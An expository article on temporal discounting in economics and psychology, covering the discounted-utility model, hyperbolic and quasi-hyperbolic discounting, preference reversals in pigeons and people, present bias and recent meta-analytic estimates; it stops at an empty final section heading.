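# Temporal discounting: why immediate and delayed outcomes are valued differently

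## What temporal discounting is

Temporal discounting, which psychologists often call delay discounting, is the fall in an outcome's present value as the delay to it grows. The outcome may be a sum of money, a meal, a pain or an extra year of life. Most decisions about saving, health and work involve weighing something now against something later, so economists and psychologists have studied how steep the fall is, what shape it has and what causes it.

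Researchers usually observe discounting by offering someone a choice, such as $50 today (the smaller-sooner option) or $80 in ten days (the larger-later option). If she takes the $50, her choice shows only that $80 in ten days is worth no more to her than $50 now. It might be worth $49 or $5. To get a closer answer, an experimenter can lower the immediate sum step by step, or ask her what sum today would be as good as $80 in ten days. If the answer is $40, that is her indifference point, the immediate amount she values as much as the delayed one.

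The discount function, D(t), is the weight a person gives now to an outcome at delay t. An immediate outcome has full weight, so D(0) = 1. Indifference points give the function's values at other delays. If a person is indifferent between 40 units of money now and 80 in ten days, and she values money in exact proportion to its amount (a large assumption), then her D at ten days is 40/80, or 0.5.

Two further terms describe how fast the curve falls. Both concern utility, the value of an outcome to the person who receives it, not its amount in money or goods. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of one unit of utility next period relative to one unit this period. With a period of ten days, the woman's discount factor is 0.5. The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the discount function falls, but papers calculate it differently. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and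 colleagues, 2016) defines it as minus the natural logarithm of the discount factor, which gives her a rate of 69 percent per ten days. It also gives a common approximation, one minus the factor, which makes her rate 50 percent. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses the formula familiar from finance, δ = 1/(1 + rate), which makes it 100 percent. The choice of formula matters little for a factor of 0.95, where the three figures are 5.1, 5 and 5.3 percent, but it matters a good deal for steep discounters.

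One indifference point is also not enough to infer how this woman values money at other delays without an assumption about the shape of the curve. If her valuation fell by the same proportion every day, her ten-day indifference point would imply a rate of about 7 percent a day, and a million dollars due in a year would be worth about a thousandth of a cent to her now, which is hard to believe of anyone.

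### Time discounting and time preference

The $40 measures how much value the delay removes, which could have several causes. She may doubt that the money will come, have a use for cash this week that she won't have next week, or simply care less about future pleasures. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including reasons to expect less utility from it, such as uncertainty or changing tastes. They use "time preference" more narrowly, for the preference for utility now over the same utility later.

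The present value of a future outcome is its expected utility multiplied by a weight, and delay can reduce either one. Suppose someone is promised $80 in ten days. If she thinks the money may never arrive, or will do little for her when it does, its expected utility is smaller. If she is certain it will do her as much good then as it would today, but values that good less because it comes later, the weight is smaller. Only this reduction in weight is time preference. A discount function computed from choices between dollar amounts combines both effects, so a high discount rate alone doesn't show that someone undervalues her own future. Frederick and colleagues suspect that if researchers removed all the other reasons for discounting, many choices would imply far less time preference than the raw figures suggest, possibly none.

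They admit that time preference is sometimes hard to separate from changes in utility. Hunger, for instance, makes food within reach more attractive. If a hungry person wants the food more but wouldn't enjoy it more, they would count the effect as time preference. If the person really does enjoy it more, the amount of utility has changed, not the weight given to it.

The distinction also resolves part of an old disagreement between economists and philosophers. The philosopher John Broome, whom Frederick and colleagues quote, observed that economists typically discount goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers typically think about discounting well-being. These positions are compatible, because a person can consistently discount next year's bread without discounting next year's happiness.

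### Interest, curvature, risk and self-control

Four things in particular get mistaken for time preference, and each can occur without it.

The market interest rate is the return on savings or the cost of borrowing. It affects what a person can do with money, whereas time preference is how she weighs utility at different times. Someone who chooses $100 now over $200 in ten years may have no time preference at all. She may choose the $100 because she can invest it at 8 percent a year and have about $216 to spend in ten years.

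Interest does not always explain a preference for earlier money. Frederick and colleagues imagine a person with several thousand dollars in an account paying 4 percent who prefers $100 today to $150 in a year. He could instead withdraw $100 from the account to spend today, accept the $150 next year, and end up $46 ahead after losing $4 in interest. His choice must have another cause, perhaps time preference, doubt about the payment, or a failure to think of the bank account. Interest also hardly matters over ten days, when $40 at 5 percent a year earns about five cents.

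Utility curvature means that each extra unit of money or consumption adds less value than the last. One way it can distort estimates of discounting is through the size of the sums offered. If $80 is less than twice as good as $40, then a woman who is indifferent between $40 now and $80 in ten days gives the later utility more than half weight. If the utility of a sum were its square root, for example, that weight would be √40/√80, or about 0.71, instead of the 0.5 implied by the dollar amounts. Researchers often assume that curvature is negligible over such small amounts, since $80 barely changes a person's total wealth. Frederick and colleagues doubt this, because people seem to judge an offered sum by itself and not as an addition to everything they own.

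Curvature also matters when a person's circumstances are going to change. In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the American economist Irving Fisher describes a man who has $5,000 a year and expects to have $10,000 a year in ten years. The man values a dollar now far more than a dollar in ten years. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to him once his income has doubled, he will treat $1 now and $2 in ten years as equal even if he gives both years the same weight. Fisher also describes the owner of a strawberry patch. In winter, the owner might give two boxes due in six months for one box today. In season, when he has more fruit than he can use, he might give two boxes for the promise of one next winter.

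People who expect to be richer have a reason to want money early, but people who expect to be poorer have little reason to want it late, because they can take it now and keep it. In *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1888), the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk considers a clerk of fifty who earns £100 a year and expects a retirement allowance of perhaps £30. A shilling will do the clerk more good when he is old, but he can take it now and save it until then. The exceptions are goods that spoil, such as strawberries, and unusual cases such as Böhm-Bawerk's example of a rich man about to go to prison, who would gladly pay for a hundred good dinners now to be sure of ten in prison.

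Fisher called all of this time preference, or impatience, which can mislead readers used to the modern literature. He meant the extra desire for one more unit of present goods over one more unit of future goods, whatever its source, so his term includes the effect of a rising or falling income. In the narrower sense now common, the strawberry grower's changes of mind show no time preference.

Risk is the chance that the later outcome will not come, or that the person will not be there to enjoy it. If a coin toss decided whether the $80 arrived, a woman who had no time preference and valued money in proportion to its amount would also settle on $40. Böhm-Bawerk applied the same arithmetic to death, reasoning that a utility of 100 that we have an even chance of living to see is worth about 50 to us now. The Scottish economist John Rae considered time preference without risk in *Statement of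 Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy* (1834). He thought that perhaps nobody would care equally about a good today and an identical one twelve years off, "even though the arrival of both were equally certain." Fisher likewise defined impatience by comparing a certain dollar now with a certain dollar in a year. He also noted that risk can make people value guaranteed later money more, since a person whose later income is insecure has more use for it and so saves.

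Failure of self-control is a gap between what a person judges best and what he does. Böhm-Bawerk's example is a man who spends his salary on the day he gets it, knowing what the rest of the month will be like. On reflection, this man might give every day of the month equal weight. Another person might decide after careful thought that she wants her pleasures early, spend an inheritance by the age of forty as planned, and never regret it. She has a strong time preference and excellent self-control. Fisher described foresight as a matter of thinking and self-control as a matter of willing. Böhm-Bawerk was less sure that the two are distinct. He conceded that psychologists might find that the spendthrift gives in only because he imagines the coming weeks too faintly to be influenced by them. Purchase records would not show whether someone lacks self-control or simply prefers to spend early,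 since both kinds of spender part with their money early.

### From many motives to one number

Rae wanted to know why some societies build up more wealth than others. Part of his answer was "the effective desire of accumulation", the willingness to give up a present good for a greater one later, and he proposed to measure it by how many years people would wait for an outlay to double. In modern terms, someone who will wait ten years and no longer has a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. Rae thought affection for other people, habits of reflection and a stable, lawful society strengthened the desire. He thought the excitement of a pleasure within reach weakened it, as did the uncertainty of life, and he remarked that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts.

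Böhm-Bawerk added that we imagine our future wants incompletely, and that the wants we fail to imagine have no influence on what we do. He considered this and weakness of will much more important causes of discounting than the fear of death. He also saw that discounting need not increase steadily with delay. We may value an enjoyment available right now far more than a later one, yet value two distant enjoyments almost equally.

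Fisher dedicated his book to the memory of both men. He kept their psychological account of impatience, listing six personal traits that govern it: foresight, self-control, habit, expectation of life, concern for the lives of others, and fashion. But he also drew the choice between this year's consumption and next year's as a diagram, with one on each axis. The rate at which a person will trade one for the other generally reflects both curvature and time preference. Frederick and colleagues explain that when consumption is equal in the two years, the rate reflects only time preference.

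The diagram was hard to extend to more than two periods. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson published a formula that covered any number of periods and used a single discount rate to represent the whole list of motives. Economists adopted the formula almost at once, although Samuelson had called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as it requires.

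## Discounting at a constant rate

Samuelson's formula, now known as the discounted-utility model, gives a single value to a whole plan of consumption:

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀ is what a person consumes in the current period, c₁ is what she consumes in the next, and so on. The function u converts each amount into utility and is usually the same in every period. U is the weighted sum of these utilities. The weight is δ, the discount factor, for utility one period away and δ² for utility two periods away. Each further period multiplies the weight by δ, so the discount rate is the same at every delay. This is exponential discounting, D(t) = δ^t.

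Suppose a man has 21 jars of honey to last three winters. The utility of eating n jars in one winter is √n, and his δ is 0.5 a year. If he eats seven jars each winter, U is √7 + 0.5√7 + 0.25√7, or about 4.63. If he eats all 21 in the first winter, U is about 4.58. His best plan is to eat 16 jars, then 4, then 1, which gives 4 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) = 5.25. He has a reason to spread the honey out because of utility curvature, and a reason to eat it early because of discounting. These balance under the best plan, where a little extra honey would add the same discounted utility in any winter. Strotz (1955) derived this condition for the general case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. With a δ of 1, the man would eat seven jars every winter.

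### What Samuelson and Koopmans claimed for it

As Fievet (2021) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson's main interest was in measuring how the utility of income changes with its amount, not in choice over time. He imagined someone who receives a lump sum, spends it over a period and earns interest on whatever is left. If this person maximizes discounted total utility, his spending pattern shows how quickly the utility of an extra dollar falls. The calculation requires the person's discount rate, which Samuelson assumed to be constant for simplicity. He suggested finding it by looking for the interest rate at which the person spends at an even pace, since the interest then exactly offsets the discounting.

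Samuelson called it arbitrary to assume that people behave this way, and he also denied any connection between the utility in his formula and welfare. On his account, the score of 5.25 doesn't show that eating 16 jars in the first winter is good for the man. Frederick and colleagues note that economists soon used the formula both to describe behavior and to evaluate public policies.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans considered preferences between consumption programs that run forever, and looked for simple conditions on those preferences that would imply impatience. His postulates include continuity (a small change in a program makes only a small change in its utility), sensitivity (consumption in the first period matters) and the existence of a best and a worst program. He also assumed stationarity, which means that if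 two programs have the same first period, removing it and starting the rest one period earlier must not change which program is better. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

Together, these postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs, even though impatience is not one of them. The reason is easiest to see when total utility is a weighted sum. If every period had equal weight, a fixed improvement in each period of an endless future would add up without limit, so the weights have to shrink for the total to stay finite.

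The basic postulates do not quite produce Samuelson's formula. Koopmans (1975) pointed out in a footnote to his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, that his 1960 work allowed the discount rate to vary with the consumption path. A constant rate requires stronger independence between periods. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, derive it from stationarity and the condition that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what the person will consume afterwards. With some technical conditions, these two are equivalent to the formula with a δ between 0 and 1. Their paper also corrects a flaw in the original, where Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable program and so unintentionally forced utility to be bounded.

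The axioms set out the model's assumptions separately, so a critic can accept or reject each one. Koopmans did not argue that people satisfy them or ought to. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists largely missed this, and the derivation helped make the model look legitimate.

### Why exponential discounters keep to their plans

Suppose someone with a constant discount factor δ per period decides at date t how to weigh utility at a later date s against utility g periods after s. The earlier utility has the weight δ^(s−t) and the later one δ^(s+g−t). The ratio of the second weight to the first is δ^g, which depends on the gap between the outcomes but not on the date of the decision. The person will therefore make the same trade-off a year before the earlier outcome as on the day it arrives.

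The same reasoning applies to a whole plan. When one period passes, every remaining weight is divided by δ, and dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan has the highest total. In his first winter, the man with the honey gives the second and third winters weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A year later both weights have doubled, to 1 and 0.5, so with five jars left he still wants to eat four and keep one. Samuelson noticed in 1937 that a person who reconsidered at every instant would keep making the same decisions.

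The converse also holds, under certain assumptions. Suppose a person applies the same discount function at every date and always keeps to her plans. In period 0, she values utility in period 2 at D(2)/D(1) times utility in period 1. In period 1, the same ratio is D(1)/D(0), which equals D(1) because D(0) = 1. Because she keeps to her plans, the two ratios must be equal, so D(2) = D(1)². Comparing periods 2 and 3 in the same way gives D(3) = D(1)³, and so on. If we write δ for D(1), the discount function is D(t) = δ^t.

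If the man doesn't discount at a constant rate, he may not follow his plan. Suppose he gives this winter and the next two weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4. In the first winter, he plans to eat about 61 percent of the remaining honey in the second. But when the second winter comes, its weight is 1 and the third winter's is 0.5, so he eats 80 percent.

The converse holds only if total utility is a weighted sum, the weights depend only on delay, and the utility function doesn't shift with the date of the decision. Strotz illustrates the second condition with a man who may give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because the date is near or because it is his birthday. If only the birthday matters, the weight stays the same as the date approaches, and he has no reason to change his plan.

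*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) generalizes the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if, as it ages, the weights it gives to the remaining dates stay proportional to the weights it first gave them. For example, a traveler who cares equally about every day until her flight home, and not at all about later days, meets this condition without discounting exponentially.

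An agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next, and none to later steps, does not meet this condition. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on for as long as the agent puts off taking it. This agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An exponential discounter eventually takes it.

Callender (2021) describes a common view that rationality requires exponential discounting. The consistency proof supports at most part of that view, because it sets no limit on how steep the discounting may be. Someone with a δ of 0.01 a year, who values a reward a year away at 1% of an immediate one, still keeps to her plans.

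### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Even an exponential discounter can abandon a plan if her δ changes. If the man's δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first winter, he discounts at a constant rate on both occasions but saves more of the honey than he intended. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) separates the properties involved. An experimenter can offer a choice between $100 and a somewhat larger sum a week later by asking today with the $100 due today, asking today with the $100 due in week 4, or asking in week 4 with the $100 due that day.

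| Property | Answers that must agree |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Asked today about $100 today, and asked today about $100 in week 4 |
| Time invariance | Asked today about $100 today, and asked in week 4 about $100 in week 4 |
| Time consistency | Asked today about $100 in week 4, and asked in week 4 about $100 in week 4 |

There are only three answers to compare, so any two of the properties imply the third. Passing a test of stationarity therefore guarantees that someone is time-consistent only if her preferences are also time-invariant, and researchers had usually assumed that they were.

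Halevy tested this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. For each question, the students chose between $100 and sums from $99 to $110 a week later, and some of them received real payments based on their choices. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 35 percent gave the same answer all three times. Another 13 percent were time-consistent but not stationary. A further 21 percent gave matching answers on the first day but a different answer in week 4, and a single session would have misjudged this group most badly. In all, 48 percent were time-consistent, or almost 60 percent ignoring differences of one dollar. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar figures.

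Some of these changes of mind probably have little to do with time preference. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one of the two weeks, and only four of them gave the same answer in both weeks. Halevy suggests that many were short of cash, but this doesn't explain all the inconsistency, because 15 of the 53 stationary students who never showed this extreme impatience were also inconsistent.

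### Assumptions that are easy to miss

The formula applies to a person's total consumption, so she has to judge any new offer by how it changes all her existing plans. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a chance to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years. If a woman needs the $5,000 for a car to get to work and can't borrow, she may do well to refuse. If the money is in savings and she has no other use for it, she should probably accept, though her δ is the same in both cases. The principle is sensible, but few people have a spending plan for the next five years, let alone one they recalculate with every offer. If they judge the offer by itself, their answer is a poor guide to δ.

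The formula also treats periods as independent, so what someone consumes one day has no effect on what she wants on another. In fact, most people who ate Italian food last night are more willing to eat Thai food tonight. Neither founder of the model defended the assumption. Samuelson later remarked that yesterday's wine affects today's choice between wine and milk, and Koopmans conceded that independence was not very realistic. Treating a week's dinners as one item of consumption removes much of the problem, but it doesn't help with habits that last for years. Adding up utilities also rules out a preference for steadiness itself, because the formula rates a calm month and a month of alternating delight and misery as equally good if their discounted totals match.

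Finally, the model applies one discount rate to all goods. Frederick and colleagues observe that if people discounted different pleasures differently, we would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". A woman might eat chocolate on the day she buys it but happily book a holiday eleven months ahead. A defender of the model can say that the smell of chocolate raises the utility of eating it now, or that she enjoys looking forward to the trip. Either may be true, so her behavior doesn't refute the single rate. But the more such explanations we need, the less we can predict from δ what she will do.

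### The discount factor in repeated games

Game theorists use the same δ to work out when self-interested players can cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each gets 3 units of utility if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

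Now let them play round after round with no known end. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

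δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 2 units now and loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, those later losses are worth 2 units today, so the player is indifferent. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 units and defection 14. Because δ is constant, the comparison is the same in round fifty as in round one. The threat of permanent defection is also believable, since a player whose partner will always defect does better by defecting too. A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect will do so at any δ.

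The δ in this condition combines time preference with the chance that there will be a next round. If a player gives utility in the next round a weight of 0.95 and the game has a 90 percent chance of continuing, her δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If the chance of continuing is only 50 percent, δ is 0.475 and cooperation fails, though she is no less patient. Lattimore and Hutter mention that exponential discounting in general can be read in a similar way, with δ as an agent's chance of surviving each step. For cooperation to last, the chance of continuing has to stay high enough from round to round. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it whatever has happened before. Defection in the round before that then can't be punished, so they will defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

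The time between rounds also matters. For someone whose δ is 0.5 a year, cooperating with a partner she meets once a year is only just worthwhile. If she is sure to meet the partner every week, her δ per round is about 0.987, far above the threshold for cooperation.

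## Discount rates that fall with delay

If the woman who values $80 in ten days at $40 discounted at a constant rate, a million dollars in a year would be worth almost nothing to her. Psychologists usually avoid this absurdity by using a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D, and a larger k means steeper discounting. The American psychologist James Mazur proposed this equation in 1987, and it is the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. The woman's k is 0.1 per day, because 80/(1 + 0.1 × 10) is 40. On this curve, a million dollars in a year is worth about $27,000 to her now, which is still very impatient but imaginable.

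The discount rate at delay D is k/(1 + kD). For a person whose k is 0.1 per day, the rate starts at 10 percent a day and falls to 5 percent at a delay of ten days and 2 percent at forty.

### How a preference reverses

If someone offers her $50 now or $80 in ten days, she takes the $50, because the $80 is worth only $40 to her. If both payments are delayed by another thirty days, the $50 is worth 50/(1 + 3), or $12.50, and the $80 is worth 80/(1 + 4), or $16, so she prefers to wait for the $80. If she keeps using the same curve as the dates approach, she will switch to the $50 a little under a week before it is due, a change called a preference reversal.

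An exponential discounter can't reverse in this way, however steeply she discounts, because adding thirty days multiplies the value of both options by δ³⁰.

Hyperbolic discounting does not predict a reversal for every pair of options. If the later payment were $110 instead of $80, the woman would wait for it at any distance, since even with no added delay it is worth $55 to her, more than the earlier $50. Hyperbolic discounting also predicts that people will be extremely patient about the distant future. Once both dates are more than 490 days away, she would wait ten extra days to get $51 instead of $50.

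If she answers both questions on the same day, her answers show only that her preferences are not stationary. Some of the students in Halevy's study also had non-stationary preferences but didn't change their minds later.

### The pigeon experiments

Ainslie (2015), a psychiatrist who did some of the early work, traces the hyperbola to experiments in which pigeons pecked at two keys for grain. The birds divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key delivered grain and how much it delivered. When the experimenters delayed the grain after a successful peck, the birds pecked in inverse proportion to the delay. This pattern, the matching law, suggested that the value of a single reward might also be inversely proportional to its delay. But an immediate reward would then be infinitely valuable. The 1 in Mazur's denominator prevents this by giving an immediate reward its full value.

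Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested for reversals directly. Six hungry pigeons chose between a green key, which gave them two seconds of access to food, and a white key, which gave them four seconds of access but made them wait four seconds longer. The experimenters varied the delay common to both keys from a hundredth of a second to 12 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whichever key the bird chose, so taking the small meal didn't bring the next meal any sooner. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months.

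When the delay common to both meals was close to zero, all six birds preferred the small meal. As that delay grew, all six switched to the large meal before it reached eight seconds. When the experimenters restored the original delay, four birds went back to the small meal on nearly every trial, but two kept choosing the large one. Those two may have formed a habit or learned to wait, but in either case the delays alone don't explain their choices.

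Mazur designed his experiment to find the shape of the curve. His pigeons chose between two seconds of grain after a fixed delay and six seconds of grain after a delay that he adjusted. He lengthened the adjustable delay when a bird kept choosing the larger meal and shortened it when the bird kept choosing the smaller one, until the bird chose the two about equally often. He then repeated this with other fixed delays.

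The two kinds of discounting make different predictions here. For an exponential discounter, adding a second to the wait for the small meal should add exactly one second to the wait it will accept for the large meal. For a hyperbolic discounter that values grain in proportion to feeding time, the point of indifference is

2/(1 + kd) = 6/(1 + kL),

where d is the wait for the small meal and L is the wait for the large one. Rearranging gives L = 3d + 2/k, so each second added to the short wait should add three seconds to the long one. Mazur's birds did accept more than one extra second for each second he added, as the hyperbola requires.

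People show reversals too, but not in every setting. According to Ainslie, they reversed when the reward was relief from a loud noise, and they regularly do so when choosing between sums of money weeks, months or years away. They did not reverse when experimenters paid them small amounts of money during a session. Such payments may not be comparable to a pigeon's grain, because people can't spend the money until the session is over.

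### Present bias

Economists mostly use a simpler model. It keeps Samuelson's formula but multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor, β:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used this formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own utility against that of later generations (Ericson and Laibson, 2018, *Intertemporal Choice*). In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson applied it to one person at different times and called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates the steep early fall of the hyperbola but is almost as easy to work with as an exponential. If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, for example, the weight drops from 1 to about 0.59 after one period, and then by only 1 percent per period. A β below 1 represents present bias. When β is 1, the formula is the same as Samuelson's.

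Suppose a man has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, and a chore would lose him 6 units of utility on the day he does it and gain him 8 the day after. The day before the chore, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so the chore is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6), or 1.4 units, and he plans to do it. When the day comes, only the gain is still multiplied by 0.7. The chore is now worth −6 + (0.7 × 8), or −0.4 units, so he puts it off.

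O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue that we can know exponential discounting is wrong without seeing anyone change a plan. At a constant rate, someone who cares 0.1 percent less about tomorrow than about today gives a year from now a weight of about 0.69. That may seem reasonable for next year, but the person would also have to give the eighth year a weight of 0.69 relative to the seventh, which they consider unrealistic. With β, a person can discount noticeably between today and tomorrow and hardly at all between two distant years. The argument relies only on a rough judgment about how people value distant years.

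### People who foresee the problem and people who don't

What the man does next depends on how he expects to behave in the future. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguish sophisticates, who know that they will be present-biased in the future, from naifs, who think their future selves will share their current priorities. A naif who puts off the chore today expects to do it tomorrow, because doing it then still looks worth 1.4 units. The next day he puts it off again for the same reason. He can repeat this for months, sincerely intending each time to do the chore the next day.

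A sophisticate knows that he won't do the chore tomorrow unless something forces him to, so on the day before, he would give up as much as 1.4 units of utility for a commitment device, such as a deadline with a penalty. The naif would give up nothing for one, because he expects to do the chore anyway and thinks the device would only remove options he might want.

Foresight helps people with some decisions and hurts them with others. Suppose someone must file a form by Thursday. Filing takes 6 units of effort on Monday, 8 on Tuesday, 11 on Wednesday and 15 on Thursday, and brings the same later benefit whichever day she does it. She also has a voucher for one restaurant dinner this week, which would be worth 6, 8, 11 or 15 units to her on those same days. Her δ is 1, and her β is 0.7 if she is present-biased.

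| | Files the form | Uses the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Monday, at a cost of 6 | Thursday, for a dinner worth 15 |
| Sophisticate | Tuesday, at a cost of 8 | Monday, for a dinner worth 6 |
| Naif | Thursday, at a cost of 15 | Wednesday, for a dinner worth 11 |

On Monday, the naif compares a cost of 6 now with a cost of 8 tomorrow, which she weighs as 5.6, and decides to wait. She makes the same mistake on Tuesday and Wednesday. The sophisticate realizes on Tuesday that she wouldn't file on Wednesday, so her alternative to filing now is a cost of 15 on Thursday. She files on Tuesday because she weighs that later cost as 10.5, which is more than the 8 she would pay now.

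With the voucher, the same foresight makes her worse off. She knows that on Wednesday she would take the dinner worth 11, because Thursday's would feel worth only 10.5. On Tuesday, waiting would therefore get her Wednesday's dinner, which she values at 7.7, so she would take Tuesday's dinner, worth 8. On Monday, waiting would get her only Tuesday's dinner, which she values at 5.6, so she eats on Monday. Cooperation unravels in the same way in a repeated game with a known last round. The naif waits longer because she wrongly believes she will hold out until Thursday. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for a one-time activity of this kind, even a slight present bias can severely harm naifs when the costs are immediate and sophisticates when the rewards are immediate.

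Most people seem to be partly aware of their self-control problems. Those who join savings clubs or check into alcohol clinics seem to know that they have a problem, while those who repeatedly predict that they will quit smoking tomorrow seem to underestimate it. Laibson quotes Strotz, who took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he earned less interest that way. Ainslie reports that pigeons and rats can also learn to use devices whose only effect is to stop them from reversing their choices later, though they may learn this through repetition rather than foresight.

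Laibson suggested that people commit themselves on a much larger scale by owning illiquid assets (ones that are hard to sell), such as houses and pensions. He compared them to the goose that laid golden eggs, since they are valuable if left alone and costly to cash in early. American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and more than two-thirds of that was illiquid. If people rely on such assets for self-control, new financial products that make it easy to borrow against them could reduce saving and leave people worse off.

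Holding illiquid assets is weak evidence of sophistication, however. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in their 2015 paper that these assets tend to pay higher returns, so a naif who expects to leave his savings alone would buy them too. Someone who keeps buying small, expensive packets of snacks may be limiting her own consumption, or may predict each time that she won't want many. A clearer sign would be people paying for a restriction that brings no other benefit. Ericson and Laibson note that markets rarely offer such pure commitments, and that people usually won't pay much for them even in laboratory experiments. We would expect this if present bias is common but most people underestimate their own.

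### The front-end delay test

Because β affects only the comparison between the present and everything later, an experimenter can look for it by adding the same front-end delay to both options. For example, someone might choose between $50 today and $80 in ten days, and then between $50 in thirty days and $80 in forty. β lowers the value of only the $80 in the first choice, but it lowers both values by the same proportion in the second, so it doesn't affect which option the person prefers there. If the person takes the $50 in the first choice and the $80 in the second, present bias would explain the switch.

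Discount rates fall with delay in both the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models, but the models' predictions differ for longer front-end delays (the wait until the earlier outcome). For a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.1, the weight of an outcome relative to one ten days earlier is 0.5 if the earlier outcome is immediate, 0.67 if it is ten days away and 0.75 if it is twenty days away, and it keeps rising. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, the relative weight is 0.7 if the earlier outcome is immediate and 1 otherwise. For an exponential discounter, it is constant.

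In this test, a front-end delay could make people more patient even if they have no present bias. Money today is in the person's hand, while money in ten days might not come or might take some trouble to collect, and a front-end delay makes the two payments alike in these respects. Some researchers have suggested putting a front-end delay on every payment to remove this problem, but O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that this also removes any present bias. If people then discount at a constant rate, the result is evidence against the hyperbola, but it is what the β-δ model predicts.

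They also think that β-δ describes the psychology better than the hyperbola does, though they admit that few studies compare the two directly. In one that does, *Delay discounting of monetary rewards over a wide range of amounts*, Green, Myerson and colleagues asked people about hypothetical sums from $20 to $10 million, and a hyperbola-like curve fitted the answers better than β-δ did. But nobody in that study could get anything immediately, so if present bias is about immediate pleasures, hypothetical money is a poor way to detect it.

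Researchers also don't know how soon a payment must arrive to count as immediate. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) mentions an experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. An experimenter who promises payment "today" but sends it in the evening may therefore accidentally add a front-end delay.

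Researchers can also ask the same people again later, as Halevy did. In an experiment published in 2022, Cheung, Tymula and Wang had people divide food and money between an earlier and a later date, once in advance and once on the earlier date itself. People allocated 4.2 percent more food and 7 percent more money to the earlier date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. As in Halevy's experiment, changes in people's circumstances between the two sessions could explain part of the difference.

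### How large the bias is

The best available estimates of β come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), in which Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined the results of 86 studies. They estimated β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). They adjusted the money estimate to correct for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers to publish or highlight some results more than others. They found no sign of selective reporting in the studies of other rewards.

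The bias for money is small. On top of any ordinary discounting, people treat $100 later as if it were about $94. For other rewards, the reduction is four times as large, which gives a β of about 0.75. Someone with a β of exactly 0.75 would be indifferent about the chore that takes 6 units of effort today and brings 8 units of benefit tomorrow. Cheung and colleagues found that the bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food, so an average person would probably do this chore on time, though someone a little more biased would not.

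The earlier meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, published in final form in 2021, covered 220 estimates from 28 articles. All used the convex time budget, a method in which people divide a sum between two dates. Imai and colleagues also found that people are present-biased on average and that researchers modestly over-report the bias. Many individual estimates were too imprecise to rule out a β of 1, but those that did rule it out pointed to present bias rather than its opposite.

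The two analyses differ on how much the type of reward matters. Imai and colleagues found that it was the main reason estimates varied, but its effect weakened once they corrected for selective reporting. In Cheung and colleagues' larger collection, the gap between money and other rewards remains wide after the correction. The earlier analysis had less evidence for estimating the difference, because most of its studies paid money and only a few used tedious work. A gap also makes sense in theory, because people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Individual studies can still go the other way, as in the food and money experiment, where the bias was somewhat larger for money.

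### What no discount function can explain

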